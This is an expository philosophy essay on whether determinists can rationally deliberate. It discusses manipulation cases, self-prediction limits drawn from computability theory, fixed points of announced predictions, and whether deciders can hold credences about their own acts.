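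If Nadia were told instead that the shop had run out of one of the flavours, she might choose pistachio and be unable to have it. The astrologer's news carries no such risk, because the closed flavour is one she won't choose, and she will get whichever one she does choose. The man in the room can't be sure of getting what he chooses, and this seems a good enough reason to treat the two kinds of obstacle differently.

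Determinism, however, closes 31 of the 32 flavours, not just one. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that someone with a hundred options can decide rationally if she knows that one of them is blocked, but not if she knows that only one is available. Kapitan holds that Nadia can deliberate even if she is a full determinist, but he expects intuitions to clash and suggests that experimental psychology might have to settle the matter. The number of closed flavours may make deliberation feel more pointless, but it does not affect the argument, because Nadia will get the flavour she chooses even if determinism rules out her choosing the other 31.

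### A deliberator who believes she is manipulated

Cohen tries to show that an obstacle inside the mind can rule out rational deliberation just as a locked door can. In Cohen's example, Betty can press a left button and receive $1,000, or press a right button and have the money go to the charity Oxfam. She is in debt, but she believes that Oxfam would use the money to help people who are far worse off. She also believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to settle which button she will press, and that they will make her press it by briefly strengthening or weakening her egoism while she deliberates. She doesn't know which they will do. According to Cohen, Betty satisfies all the conditions that deliberation-compatibilists have recently proposed, including Pereboom's, but she cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press.

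He then changes what Betty believes in three steps:

1. In Case 1, neuroscientists manipulate her while she deliberates.
2. In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life to press one of the buttons.
3. In Case 3, the training practices of her community shaped her reasoning so that she will press one of them.
4. In Case 4, nobody has manipulated her, and the past states of the universe and the laws of nature determine what she will press.

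Cohen sees no difference between neighbouring cases that could affect whether Betty can deliberate. He concludes that if she can't deliberate in Case 1, she can't in Case 4 either, and Case 4 describes any ordinary determinist.

Cohen supports his verdict on Case 1 with a principle about causal influence. Suppose you believe that someone else will do one of two things, and that you can't affect which. One would guarantee that a certain event happens, and the other would guarantee that it doesn't. According to the principle, you then can't rationally deliberate about whether to let the event happen. For example, Alex is watching billiards on television. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, the 14 ball will go in, and if he strikes it to the right, the 7 ball will. Alex can't deliberate about which ball to let in. Cohen thinks that Betty is in the same position with respect to the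 neuroscientists.

Caruso replies that Alex plays no part in causing the ball to go into the pocket, whereas Betty's own decision helps cause her to press a button. He thinks this is all the causal influence rational deliberation requires, and so Betty can deliberate in all four cases. Cohen anticipated this reply. He allows that his principle could include an exception for the deliberator's own decisions, but he finds the exception ad hoc and expects his opponents to disagree. They have good reason to, since a person's own decisions are exactly what she would expect to influence by deliberating.

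But Caruso may be conceding too much about Case 1. Cohen stipulates that the neuroscientists do not alter Betty's judgement about what she has most reason to do. They alter only her egoism, and this is enough to settle which button she presses:

| | Betty judges that she should give the money to Oxfam | Betty judges that she should keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists strengthen her egoism | She presses left and keeps it | She presses left and keeps it |
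| Neuroscientists weaken her egoism | She presses right and gives it | She presses right and gives it |

Her judgement makes no difference to what she does in either row. So Case 1 looks very much like the room with two doors, with the obstacle between the judgement and the act. Ordinary determinism is different, because Ted's action normally depends on what he judges best.

Cohen argues that Betty nonetheless satisfies the efficacy condition, because it concerns only what she would do under normal conditions, and she believes that her conditions are not normal. But the man in the room could likewise say that a locked door makes his conditions abnormal. Cohen also considers a weaker condition, which requires her to believe only that she might, under the actual conditions, do whatever she judged best. If "might" means "for all she knows", then the man in the room also satisfies this condition,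 and the condition no longer explains why he can't deliberate. If "might" means something stronger, then Betty does not satisfy it, because she knows there is one button she would not press even if she judged it best.

A deliberation-compatibilist can therefore agree that Betty can't rationally deliberate about which button to press in Case 1, but deny that this is true in Case 4. Cohen criticises replies of this kind when they rely on the neuroscientists' intentions. He says it would be strange if Betty could deliberate as long as she believed that the neuroscientists were zombies without consciousness. This criticism is fair, but the difference shown in the table doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Cohen could stipulate that Betty's judgement makes no difference in Case 4 either, but then she would no longer be an ordinary deliberator.

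### Can she decide to do what may be impossible?

Chevarie-Cossette argues differently, starting from the decision at the end of deliberation. There is something wrong with saying "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot." He explains that people make decisions to plan and to coordinate with others, and nobody can make a good plan around an act she believes is impossible. It seems almost as bad to say, "Either I can't run or I can't swim, and I don't know which, but I shall run." Yet a leeway sceptic choosing between running and swimming has to think something like this. So, he argues, she cannot rationally decide to do either, and therefore cannot rationally deliberate. Nor can she deliberate instead about what to try, as the man in the room can, because she believes she also can't try anything except what she will in fact try.

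Skye, the sceptic in his example, can reply that once she decides to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she is able to. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that this puts her in a better position than someone facing a locked door. But he objects that between deciding and drawing this inference, she is briefly committed to something that, as far as she can tell, she may be unable to do. He adds that sometimes this lasts much longer. If she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects that she won't go, then as a sceptic she must also suspect that she can't. Someone who believes in real alternatives could suspect that she won't go and still be sure that she is able to.

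People sometimes have good reason to consider acts they may be unable to perform. Karen Nielsen gives the example of a climber whose hand is stuck under a boulder. He may doubt that he has the courage to cut it off, but he would be foolish not to consider it. This counts against the view that a deliberator must believe that she can take each of her options. It is less of a problem for Chevarie-Cossette, who requires only that a deliberator not believe that she lacks alternatives. He adds that when the stakes are this high, it may be irrational to conclude that the act is impossible.

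The sceptic could instead appeal to efficacy again and say that Skye's decision to run is reasonable because she will run if she decides to. Chevarie-Cossette replies that this amounts to a conditional account of "can", on which a person can do whatever she would do if she decided to. On that account, Skye can do many things she never does, so leeway scepticism is false. Chevarie-Cossette considers it ad hoc for the sceptic to avoid this result by using one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for freedom.

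This is awkward for a leeway sceptic, but Ted can be a determinist without being a leeway sceptic. He can say that he is able to stay on the sofa, meaning that he would stay if he decided to, and plan accordingly. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that determinists can deliberate rationally if they believe that determinism leaves them real alternatives. Even the sceptic might manage to deliberate rationally by dropping the word "can" and using the conditional directly. She would still know what would happen if she decided to run or if she decided to swim, and it is hard to see what else she needs to make a plan.

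### Is determined deliberation still deliberation?

Levy doubts that deliberation requires any belief in freedom. In a variation on the two doors, Sally knows that one door is locked and the other unlocked, but not which is which. She also knows that the unlocked door is the one an infallible predictor has predicted she will choose. Levy thinks Sally can deliberate, because she knows that which door she goes through depends on the result of her deliberation.

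Sally's case is harder to assess with Pereboom's conditions than the original one. Suppose that she is going to choose the left door. If she had judged the right door best, she would have gone through it if the predictor would then have predicted differently, but not if we hold fixed which door is actually locked. Either way, Sally knows that the predictor is infallible, so she can be confident, as the man in van Inwagen's room could not, that the door she chooses will open.

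Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, deny that Sally is deliberating, whether or not her beliefs are consistent. They define deliberation as an extended mental process in which an agent weighs incompatible options and eventually chooses one through her own effort, and they hold that she must initiate and control this process. If determinism is true, the initial state of the world and the laws of nature fix every step of her thinking, including when it begins. They conclude that nobody in a deterministic world controls her own thinking, and so nobody deliberates, though it may seem to people that they do. On their view, someone who believed in determinism could still deliberate in a world where people had libertarian free will, though her belief would be false.

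They also argue that Sally has no need to think, since whichever door she grabs will be the unlocked one. That is true if she only wants to get out. But if one door leads to a garden and the other to a cellar, grabbing a door without thinking could land her in the cellar. She would be worse off there, even though the predictor had foreseen her choice.

Pećnjak and Anić's main argument depends on what control requires. If you control a process only when you start it independently of everything that came before, then nobody controls anything in a deterministic world. But then a thermostat doesn't control a room's temperature either, and we ordinarily say that it does, because the heating goes on or off depending on the reading. Ted's thinking controls his legs in a similar way, and he can also control his thinking to some extent, as when he notices that he has forgotten about the opening minutes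 of the game and reconsiders. Pećnjak and Anić may reserve the word "deliberation" for something stronger, but they would then need another word for the activity the original puzzle was about, which Ted does when he thinks about what to do and doesn't do when he reaches for a beer out of habit.

### Does deliberating feel undetermined?

If determinism is true, the experience of deliberating might still be misleading. John Searle wrote that whenever we act, we are convinced that we could be doing something else, "all other conditions remaining the same". If that is what we experience, determinism implies that our experience is wrong. Adolf Grünbaum thought that the feeling shows only that we could have acted differently if a different motive had prevailed.

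Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, add a third interpretation, on which options feel open because nothing the person knows or believes rules them out. This is close to the openness that Kapitan and Pereboom describe. Of the three, only Searle's interpretation conflicts with determinism. Honma and colleagues distinguish all three from the sense of producing the action oneself. Timothy O'Connor reports this sense when he decides to go for a walk on an autumn evening and the decision does not seem to him to be just the sum of the forces acting on him. This experience can also be interpreted in some ways that fit determinism and others that do not.

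Honma and colleagues also survey psychological studies of how non-philosophers experience deliberation, but they do not say which view is correct. They identify four general problems with such research: people's experiences may vary, their beliefs may affect what they experience, their reports may be unreliable, and it is unclear how relevant the experience is to the philosophical question. They recommend working out how to investigate the experience before using it to settle disputes about free will.

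Some limits on what the experience could establish are clear without a study. Kapitan imagines someone choosing between an apple, an orange and a peach who is not aware of anything that makes her choose one of them. Her experience may justify her in saying that, as far as she can tell, she is free to eat any of the three, but it could not justify her in saying that nothing in the past determines which she will eat. Ted can likewise tell from his experience on the sofa that he hasn't made up his mind, but he learns nothing from it about what the world of 1900 entails.

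## Can a deterministic system predict its own decision?

Ted can deliberate partly because he doesn't know what he will decide. On Pereboom's account, if he worked out his decision in advance and became certain of it, he could no longer deliberate rationally. In a deterministic world, the state of the world already entails what Ted will do, but he may not be able to work it out in advance, even in principle. Ismael's contrary device is also deterministic, and nobody can correctly tell it in advance what it will do.

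### A box that does the opposite

One version of the device is a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. Nothing in the box is random. Anyone who knows which prediction the box will receive can say with certainty which light will flash, except the person whose prediction goes into it.

Suppose that Laplace's intelligence, which knows everything about the past, has to feed its prediction to the box. Determinism seems to guarantee that the prediction will be right, but the box is wired to make it wrong. Ismael compares this to the story of a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. The contradiction disappears if we treat the intelligence as part of the physical world. Earlier causes fix its prediction, which then helps to cause a flash that doesn't match it. The past and the laws entail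 both events. Determinism requires that the colour of the light follow from the past, but not that anyone be able to tell the box which colour it will be.

Ismael also denies that anything inside the world could know as much as Laplace's intelligence. Newton's laws and a list of past events, however long, still allow a later event either to happen or not, because something missing from the list might exert a force that changes the result. The list entails the event only if we add that nothing else existed, and nobody could establish that by observing one place after another. In relativity, some events that affect the result are always too far away for a signal from them to have arrived yet, as with the starlight that kept Mary outdoors.

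Someone trying to predict the box has a different problem from this lack of information. In a quiet laboratory, the colour of the light depends on almost nothing except the input, but the input is his own prediction, so he would have to predict that first. If he expects to say "green", he can infer that the box will flash red. That gives him a reason to say "red", but then the box will flash green. Neither more knowledge of the past nor a faster computer would help him.

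### A program that runs its own predictor

Computer scientists can prove a similar result without anyone having to reveal a prediction. Suppose that a programmer claims to have written a program called Predict. Given the text of any program that outputs 0 or 1, or else runs forever, Predict is supposed to return "0", "1" or "never". We can then write another program, Contrary, which does the following:

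1. It makes a copy of its own text, which a standard programming technique allows.
2. It runs Predict on that text.
3. If Predict returns "1", it outputs 0. If Predict returns "0" or "never", it outputs 1.

Whatever Predict returns about Contrary is false. There are only three possibilities:

- Predict gives a wrong answer.
- Predict runs forever without giving an answer. Contrary then gets stuck at step 2 and also runs forever, so "never" would have been correct, but Predict does not return it.
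- Contrary cannot carry out step 2, because Predict is not something it can run or needs more time or memory than Contrary has.

The most obvious way to write Predict is to have it run the other program and wait for the result. Contrary would then run Predict, which would run Contrary, which would run Predict again, and neither would ever finish.

Alan Turing used this kind of argument in the 1930s to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies it to decisions. He models a decider as a program that takes a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. No general method can determine what every decider will decide, or even whether it will reach a decision. A decider that can simulate any decider, including itself, must sometimes fail to answer questions about its own future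 decisions. Even if a method is allowed occasional mistakes, improving it can only reduce them, not eliminate them. Lloyd thinks these results apply equally to a person choosing lunch and to a dog deciding whether to fight or run away, because he assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics.

### Is predicting slower than deciding?

Ted won't deliberate forever. If he hasn't got up by kick-off, we can count that as a decision to stay. Lloyd's other proof gives every decider a similar deadline. A decider has T steps of computation to answer, where T depends on the length of the question and of the decider's own description, and failing to answer in time counts as no. We can then always predict the decision by running the decider for T steps, but it remains to be settled whether there is a faster way.

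Suppose we number all the deciders, and let f(d, k) be 1 if decider d answers yes to question k before its deadline and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that some method could always calculate f within the deadline. Then we could build a new decider, g, that takes question k, calculates how decider k would answer it, and gives the opposite answer:

g(k) = 1 − f(k, k)

Since g also answers before the deadline, it is one of the deciders we numbered, say number n. Then g(n) must equal f(n, n), because both are g's answer to question n. But by definition g(n) = 1 − f(n, n), and neither 0 nor 1 equals one minus itself. So no method that works for every decider can always finish before the deadline.

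Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the underlying theorem in 1965. They also showed that a slower method, which takes a number of steps proportional to T², can calculate g. (Reversing an answer takes a little time too, so strictly the proof rules out a general method that is much faster than the deciders, not one that saves a step or two.)

Lloyd concludes that people feel free because nobody can know a decision in advance without going through a process at least as involved as making it. This goes further than the proof, because even if no shortcut works for every decider, there may be an easy one for a particular person. Lloyd gives the example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order without simulating his brain. The proof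 is also about the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a computer much faster than a brain could go through every step of someone's deliberation and still finish first.

Ismael objects that computing speed has nothing to do with why we can't predict our own decisions. If Ted had a quick way of simulating his decision, he could look at the result and then do the opposite. This is right if Ted is contrary. If he only wanted to save himself the trouble of thinking, he would still need to know whether a simulation could be quicker, and Lloyd's proof is relevant to that. (Jessica Taylor makes a related argument about an agent trying to simulate its own computer.)

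The physicists Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that the speed of a prediction does not matter to free will either. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who chooses his breakfast each morning from thousands of dishes. One day he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his apartment and his brain, and locked the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what he will do. If the computer finishes before breakfast, they can show John that it predicted the omelette. If it finishes afterwards, they can open the safe in front of him and show him the same result. Krumm and Müller think that whether John chose freely can't depend on when the computer finishes.

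They think it matters more whether the simulation included anything corresponding to John's thoughts about his wife. If the computer got the right answer in a completely different way, he might worry that those thoughts had nothing to do with his choice. They conjecture that a computer usually can't do this, because one that can reproduce the output of every program must go through most of those programs more or less step by step. If so, the safe would have contained a second copy of John's deliberation. They have not proved the conjecture or settled on an exact statement of it.

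### Can anyone tell you what you will choose?

Philosophers discussed these limits long before Lloyd. In 1950, Karl Popper argued that even in classical physics, a predicting machine cannot have complete knowledge of a system it is part of. Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and the brain, then applied this point to human choice.

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay imagines someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. He argues that even if her brain is completely deterministic, an observer who knows everything about it can't offer her an infallible prediction, because reading the prediction changes the brain state it was based on. If the observer revises the prediction to allow for this change, he must also allow for the effect of the revision, and so on without end. MacKay thinks that this distinguishes voluntary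 acts from involuntary ones. You may be unable to stop a sneeze even when someone warns you of it, but if you are told that you will choose porridge, you can make up your mind again. MacKay accepts that the observer could predict the choice correctly if he didn't tell her the prediction.

MacKay developed the argument in *Mind* in 1960 and in later work. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) reconstructs it as depending mainly on the claim that a person's beliefs are part of her brain state. Suppose an observer finds that her brain is in state B. If she comes to believe "my brain is in state B", she has a belief that was not part of B, so the description is out of date. There can therefore be no complete and current description of her beliefs that she "would be correct to believe and incorrect to disbelieve". MacKay inferred that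 she is not obliged to believe a prediction based on such a description, even if everyone else ought to accept it. Coghill thinks that this inference contains a modal fallacy, an error in reasoning about necessity, but that the argument can work if restated in terms of possible worlds.

A simpler difficulty is that MacKay moves too quickly from brain states to acts. If Ted's wife tells him that he is about to get up, she changes the state of his brain, but he may well get up anyway. Many different patterns of firing can lead to the same act, as they did when the monkey reached for the fruit. Suppose Ted would get up whether he believed her, disbelieved her or never heard her. Then he would be correct to believe her prediction and incorrect to disbelieve it. An observer who allowed for the prediction's effect on Ted would find that it did not change what Ted did, so the observer could stop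 there and MacKay's regress would end.

MacKay could reply that Ted still has the power to prove his wife wrong. He does, in the sense that he would stay on the sofa if he decided to. But her prediction can be true even if he has a power that he isn't going to use. MacKay's argument works against complete descriptions of what someone believes, and against predictions that would change that person's mind. It does not show that people can never predict their own voluntary acts.

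### Can someone escape a secret prediction?

The box can't react to a prediction that nobody gives it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person sometimes can, because she may be able to work out the prediction for herself. Suppose that Carol cares more about surprising Paul than about which way she turns. Paul is trying to infer from his information about her whether she will turn left or right. Carol knows what information he has and can work out whatever follows from it before she chooses. Scriven's argument then goes as follows:

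1. Suppose that Paul's information implies, correctly, that Carol will turn left.
2. Carol can work this out, so she knows that Paul will predict it.
3. She therefore turns right.
4. This contradicts the supposition, so the information does not imply a correct prediction.

Paul might still guess correctly, but he would have no grounds for confidence. Scriven compares the result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that a mathematical system of a certain kind always leaves some formula unprovable, however much we strengthen it. Paul can likewise learn more about Carol and predict some choices he couldn't before, but once she knows what he has learned, she can make herself unpredictable to him again. Scriven did not think this refuted determinism. After Carol has turned right, someone could explain exactly why she did, and he took determinism to mean that events can always be explained this way,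 not that they can always be predicted.

In reply, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), pointed out that Scriven had assumed, without noticing it, that Paul and Carol can both have enough computing power. Paul's failure is significant only if he had enough to finish his prediction, and Carol can defy the prediction only if she had enough to duplicate it. But each of them is trying to calculate what the other will do. If Carol can carry out a million steps, Paul may need two million to follow everything she does, including her attempt to simulate him, and she would then need more than two million to keep up with him. They may never be able to have enough computing power at the same time.

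"Both of them could do enough calculation" can therefore mean different things, and Lewis and Richardson accept only some of them:

| Claim | Do Lewis and Richardson accept it? |
|---|---|
| For any given Carol, there could be a Paul with enough computing power to predict her. | Yes |
| For any given Paul, there could be a Carol with enough computing power to escape him. | Yes |
| There could be a Carol who escapes every possible Paul. | No |

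Scriven needs the last claim to show that Carol's choice is unpredictable in principle. He might defend it by saying that Carol can postpone her choice until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. But if she can do this, so can Paul, and unless some amount of time is enough for both of them, neither will ever finish. Lewis and Richardson say that endless calculation is impossible even in principle.

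Their reply fits the theorem about deadlines. A slower method can predict every decider that has to answer within T steps, but a decider with a later deadline could run that method on itself and do the opposite. This rules out a universal predictor, but it doesn't show that there is a decider no predictor could predict. Scriven's argument still has some practical force, because the two sides in poker or war may have similar information and computers, so neither can rely on out-calculating the other. But even a very capable Carol, if she has only two options, can't prove two people wrong when one predicts left and the other predicts right.

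### Predictions that remain true when announced

Alvin Goldman's paper *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968) includes a story about a man who reads a detailed book about his own life and tries to refute it. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), he comes out of a daydream and remembers his plan. He thinks the book listed the action he meant to avoid for 3:19. It is now 3:21, so he believes he has succeeded. He turns the pages to check and finds that he was wrong about the time. The entry for 3:21 is "He is reading this sentence." Goldman wanted to show that we can coherently imagine a world in which a book correctly predicts the actions of someone who reads it, not to prove determinism.

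Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011) has a different version of the story, in which Fred Schmidlap reads in his book what colour socks he will wear and then puts on another colour. No book that he reads in advance can therefore be right about his socks, though a psychologist could still predict the colour if the prediction were kept secret from him. The two stories are compatible because the men react differently. The predictions in Goldman's book already allow for the mistakes its reader makes, whereas Fred always acts contrary to what he reads.

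We can state exactly when an announced prediction will be accurate. Suppose that Ted's wife tells him that the probability of his getting up is p, and let f(p) be the probability that he gets up after hearing this. Her announcement is accurate if

f(p) = p

A value of p that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point, because the function returns it unchanged. If f is continuous, meaning that Ted's response never jumps when she changes the announcement slightly, then f has at least one fixed point. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0, because no probability is less than 0, and it can't be positive when p is 1, because no probability is greater than 1. Since the difference changes continuously as p goes from 0 to 1, it must be zero for some p in that range, and that p is a fixed point.

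This works even for a contrary device with the response f(p) = 1 − p, where p is now the announced probability of a green flash. If we tell the device that it is certain to flash green, it never does, and if we tell it that green is impossible, it always flashes green. So neither a yes nor a no can be correct. But if we tell it that the probability is 1/2, it flashes green half of the time, and the announcement is accurate. (Researchers have used the same idea to design oracles that answer questions about themselves.)

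The device can respond this way only if it has a source of chance or something inside it that the predictor doesn't know about. A deterministic device with nothing hidden would give a definite response to each announcement. For example, it might flash green whenever p is less than 1/2 and red otherwise. The probability of green then jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2, so no announced probability is accurate. Even when an announcement of 1/2 is accurate, it is little use to someone who wants to know which light will flash.

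Scriven claimed that a contrary person could falsify statistical predictions just as easily as predictions of single choices. If someone predicts that she will turn left r per cent of the time, she can turn left (100 − r) per cent of the time instead. But this strategy fails when r is 50, because the prediction comes true. She would need a special rule for that case, such as always turning left, which would make her response discontinuous.

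Fixed points matter in elections too, where publishing a forecast can change how people vote. Herbert Simon, a social scientist, showed that in some circumstances a pollster can allow for this and publish a forecast that comes true. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, and loses a quarter of a point for every point the forecast is above 50. If the pollster publishes 60, she gets 57.5. If he publishes 58, she loses two points and gets 58.

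Scriven replied that voters' reactions may not be so gradual. Suppose another candidate would get 55 per cent without a forecast, but supporters who make up 10 per cent of the electorate will desert her if a forecast shows her winning. She will get 45 per cent if the pollster predicts more than 50, and 55 if he predicts 50 or less, so no forecast he publishes can be right. Scriven thought such jumps were quite likely at 50 per cent, because that is where the predicted winner changes. A pollster also needs to know how people would vote without a forecast and how they would react to one, and a single rich opponent who found out the same things could spoil the prediction.

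In other cases, more than one announcement would come true. If people withdraw their money when they hear that a bank will fail and leave it there when they hear that it won't, either forecast may be correct, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Ismael thinks we are in a similar position when we make decisions. If we ask a machine what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct. Likewise, if Ted asks himself what he will decide, whatever he decides will be the correct answer. He can therefore settle the question by considering which result he prefers, without first finding out which answer is true.

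### Does being unpredictable make a choice undetermined?

Takács goes much further and concludes from these arguments that determinism contradicts itself, because an agent in the physical world cannot predict itself. But Ismael's box is a deterministic counterexample. A contradiction arises only if we suppose both that the box works properly and that someone has fed it a correct prediction, and determinism doesn't entail that this ever happens.

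The arguments also don't prevent someone else from predicting Ted. His wife can write down what he will do and put the paper in a drawer, and she may be right every Saturday. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring Ted's brain might even know his decision before he did. Ted can't announce his decision in advance because of his own relation to it, which other people may not share.

If Ted is worried that causes from 1900 control what he does, learning that nobody can predict it should not comfort him much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism compares the worry to the thought that we are marionettes, and adds that it makes no difference whether anyone can foresee how the strings will move us. The proofs also don't guarantee that Ted will be ignorant of his decision while he deliberates. He may have given in on enough Saturdays to be fairly sure that he will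 get up for the beer, even though he hasn't yet made up his mind.

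## What may a decider believe about the act she is choosing?

Suppose Ted has wondered whether to get a beer on ten Saturdays and got up on nine of them. Before he thinks it over this afternoon, he would put the chance of his getting up at about 90 per cent. It is less clear whether he can keep believing this while he chooses. Pereboom's conditions rule out certainty about what one will do, but they allow 90 per cent.

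An act credence is the probability an agent gives, while deciding, to her performing one of the acts she is choosing among. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a rational decider should not have any. Levi's slogan for this view was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of it:

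- On the weak thesis, someone who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1.
- On the strong thesis, she does not give her options any probabilities at all.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, thinks even the weak thesis needs care, because a probability of 0 doesn't always mean something is impossible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads would not settle at one half is 0, though it is logically possible. Levi therefore requires only that each option be a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the decider fully believes excludes it. Even this may be too strict. As Rabinowicz notes, you may be sure you won't do something only because you are sure you won't consider it, and still believe you might do it if you considered it.

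The strong thesis is more surprising. It doesn't stop Ted's wife from being 90 per cent sure that he will get up, and it applies to Ted himself only while he is choosing. But it affects his other opinions too. Let E be the event that his wife is annoyed, and suppose that Ted thinks this 90 per cent likely if he gets up and 10 per cent likely if he stays. The rules of probability then give

P(up) = [P(E) − P(E | stay)] / [P(E | up) − P(E | stay)]

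If Ted also thinks it 82 per cent likely overall that his wife will be annoyed, the formula gives a probability of 0.72/0.8, or 90 per cent, that he will get up. So if he can't have a probability for getting up, he can't have one for her being annoyed either.

### A bet on what you will do

The main argument for the strong thesis depends on how we measure belief. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held in the 1920s that a degree of belief is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. We can therefore measure degrees of belief by offering bets. Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it rains tomorrow, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it at 90. Your betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this approach that is your probability for rain.

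Now suppose that getting up is worth 10 to Ted and staying on the sofa is worth 8. His brother offers him a ticket that costs 1 and pays 4 if he stays. Ted then has four options:

| | Ted gets up | Ted stays |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't buy the ticket | 10 | 8 |
| He buys the ticket | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 + 4 = 11 |

His best option is to buy the ticket and stay. If the ticket had been about rain, his willingness to pay 1 for a chance of winning 4 would have shown that he thought rain at least 25 per cent likely. But his willingness to buy this ticket doesn't show how likely he thought he was to stay. Before his brother gave him a reason to stay, he may have been almost sure that he would get up.

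Other tickets show that Ted has no betting rate for staying at all. If he buys a ticket and stays, his profit is the payout minus the price, and staying is better than getting up only if this profit is more than 2:

| Price | Payout | Price divided by payout | Profit if he stays | Does he buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | No |
| 12 | 15 | 0.8 | 3 | Yes |

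Someone with a betting rate buys a ticket if its price, as a fraction of the payout, is below that rate, and refuses it if the price is above. Ted refuses a ticket at 0.25 and buys one at 0.8, so no betting rate fits his choices. Spohn concluded that if probabilities are betting rates, people have no probabilities for the acts they are choosing among.

Levi argued instead that Ted's betting rate for the better act would have to be 1. Suppose a ticket pays 4 if Ted gets up. He can buy it at any price up to 4 and avoid a loss by getting up. Someone who would pay 4 for a ticket that pays 4 if it rains must be certain of rain, so by the same standard Ted is certain that he will get up. But then, by the weak thesis, staying is no longer one of his options. If this were true in general, people's only options would be the rational ones, and we could never use a theory of rational choice to advise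 anyone against anything. Levi thinks we should give up act credences to avoid this result.

Both arguments assume that Ted will follow through. Rabinowicz points out that if Ted suspects he will get up out of habit even after buying his brother's ticket, he has reason to refuse the ticket, because he would end up with only 9. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi replies that buying the ticket and staying is a single option, so if Ted chooses it, he cannot doubt that he will stay. That seems right if Ted makes both choices at once. But then buying the ticket is part of his decision, so we shouldn't expect it to measure a belief he had beforehand.

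Rabinowicz eventually accepts that deciders have no betting rates for their options, because the offer of a bet changes how likely they are to take them. He infers that bets cannot always measure belief, not that there is no belief to measure. James Joyce, a decision theorist who has defended act credences against Levi, likewise says that they are difficult to measure but not incoherent. This reply seems sufficient, because measuring something can change it even if it existed before. For example, a warm thermometer heats a drop of water that already had a temperature.

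Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could in principle measure an act credence without disturbing it. Ted agrees to trade a ticket that pays 4 if he stays, at a price q, without knowing whether he will have to buy it or sell it. Because he does not know which side he will be on, the agreement gives him no new reason to stay or to get up. If his credence in staying is P, buying is worth 4P − q to him on average and selling is worth q − 4P. If he is cautious and accepts only when neither value is negative, he will accept only when q = 4P, so accepting a price of 0.4 would reveal a credence of 10 per cent. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of which side they will be on, and that not every rule for choosing under uncertainty gives this result.

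Levi has since clarified that he always meant his argument to depend on the assumption that credences are betting rates. He grants that a decider could coherently have act credences of some other kind, but thinks they would be useless to her.

### Do act credences have any use?

Spohn had also argued that act credences are useless. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so he saw no point in saying that they have probabilities for their acts. Joyce agrees with part of this. *Causal decision theory*, the theory he defends, ranks acts by what they would bring about, and his general formula for the expected value of an act, which the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* discusses, also covers its main rival:

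Exp(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) × u(A, S)

The sum is over the possible states of the world S. P(S ‖ A) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does A, and u(A, S) is how good it would be to do A in that state. Suppose Ted thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that there is beer left in the fridge. Getting up is worth 12 to him if there is and 2 if there isn't, so its expected value is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2, which is 10. This calculation uses how likely he thinks it is that there is beer, but not how likely he thinks he is to get up. Joyce says that act probabilities "wash out" of the calculation, and that it is always a fallacy to reason, "I am likely to do this, so I should."

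The blog post describes a possible exception in Bob, who enjoys acting contrary to predictions, including his own. If he expects to do something, that seems to be a good reason for him not to do it. Liu and Price similarly imagine someone who does what she predicted just to prove herself right. But they add that her reason is then the fact that she made the prediction, not the probability itself. Joyce could count this fact as part of the state of the world, like the beer in the fridge, and his formula would still hold.

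If act credences wash out, we still need a reason to think that deciders have them. Joyce thinks they help to explain how a decision comes about, though not why it is rational. To regard getting up as under his control, Ted must believe that he will get up if he decides to, which Joyce writes as P(A | decides on A) = 1. Joyce also thinks that Ted has some degree of confidence that he will decide to get up, and that this changes as he deliberates. Together these give him a probability for getting up. Liu and Price object that the first belief does not require the second. Ramsey thought that we can have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having any definite degree of belief in that other thing. Joyce's case therefore depends on his view of what happens when people deliberate.

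Rabinowicz asks why Ted should have to give up his 90 per cent credence. Ted based it on nine Saturdays out of ten, and he learns nothing that weakens this evidence when he starts to deliberate. Rabinowicz adds that act credences can save effort, because there is little point in thinking seriously about an unattractive option that one is very unlikely to choose. But this could also keep people in bad habits, since someone who has never exercised would seldom consider doing so.

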